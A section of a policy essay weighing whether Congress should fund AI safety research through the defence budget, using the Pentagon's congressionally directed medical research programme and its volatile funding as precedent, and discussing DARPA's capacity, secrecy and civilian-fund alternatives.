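### Medical research in the defence budget

A closer precedent for the 1% proposal is the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, through which the Pentagon funds research on diseases that also affect civilians. The programme began after breast cancer campaigners demanded an extra $300 million for research in 1991. Each year Congress adds the money to the defence bill without a request from the president and lists the diseases to be studied, and an Army command awards competitive grants. By 2025 the programme had received more than $22 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

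In 2024 Congress put $1.51 billion into medical research through the defence bill. That equalled about 1% of the $149.5 billion the Department of War records for research, development, test and evaluation that year, although the medical money is in a separate health account. So Congress is willing to spend this much of the defence bill on research that does not develop weapons.

| Fiscal year | Medical programme ($ million) | Status |
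|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,510 | Enacted |
| 2025 | 650 | Enacted |
| 2026 | 1,270 | Enacted |
| 2027 | 916.5 | House committee's bill |

This funding has been far less secure than funding for the rest of military research. Congress cut the programme by 57% in 2025, while RDT&E fell by about 4%. The programme's research topics fell from 38 to 12. Separate funds for kidney, lung and pancreatic cancer and for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, received a total of $100 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs (CDMRP)* (2025).

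Critics have long wanted the Pentagon to stop paying for some of this research, which they call "non-defense" and irrelevant to its mission. But funding for research on brain injuries was cut despite its military relevance. Blasts often cause these injuries, and the Pentagon estimates that more than half a million service members have had one this century. The funding fell from $175 million in 2024 to $40.5 million in 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense funding to research troops’ brain injuries shrank since 2025* (2026). Shannon Connell, whose foundation raises private money for this research, told Roll Call that the cut "essentially shuts down the pipeline".

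Breast cancer research received $145 million in 2026, more than three times as much as brain injury research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for FY2026* (2026). This is probably partly because breast cancer has a large, experienced campaign behind it. AI safety has no patients to campaign for it, so its supporters might struggle to defend a similar fund once other groups wanted the money.

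### AI safety research under the Pentagon

Congress could avoid moving money between spending bills by paying defence agencies to do more AI safety research. DARPA already runs projects on reliable AI, and its staff choose research teams, write contracts and check progress, so relying on them would ease the shortage of grantmakers. Defence agencies can also use classified intelligence about how other countries attack AI systems, which a charity could not obtain.

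The Pentagon might be able to start quickly, because the House bill would let it move up to $3 billion between its accounts during the year. Moving $1.4 billion would use just under half of that allowance. But that sum would equal 30% of DARPA's 2026 budget, and even an experienced agency would find it hard to spend that much more in one year without lowering its standards.

Secrecy would reduce the value of the work. If a quarter of the new money paid for secret programmes, the same share as in RDT&E as a whole, AI companies could not use the results of about $350 million of research a year. The Pentagon would sometimes have a reason to hide a discovery even from American companies. If its researchers found a way to make many AI models ignore their safeguards, commanders might want to keep it secret for use against an enemy's systems, which would leave the same flaw in civilian models.

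Military priorities would also shape what researchers study, as they already do in DARPA's SABER programme, which mainly addresses enemy tampering. Security rules would exclude many foreign researchers, and the field already lacks experienced people. Like a non-profit, a defence agency would depend on AI companies for access to their best models.

Congress could limit these drawbacks by following the example of the medical programme and creating a separate fund inside the defence budget, with civilian reviewers, grants open to universities and non-profits, and publication unless there is a specific reason for secrecy. A fund of perhaps $200 million a year would be easier to spend well than $1.4 billion, and would still be more than twice the British AI Security Institute's budget. It should not be the field's main source of money, because Congress could cut it as suddenly as it cut medical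 research in 2025.

The case for a transfer is strongest for a small share of late-stage military research, where $1.4 billion is a minor part of the budget and some projects would fail anyway. It is much weaker for drug research, because most of the money is private and the public part still produces useful medicine. Supporters of either transfer would need to explain why it is better than a 0.5% levy on AI investment, which would raise the same amount without taking money from defence or medical research.
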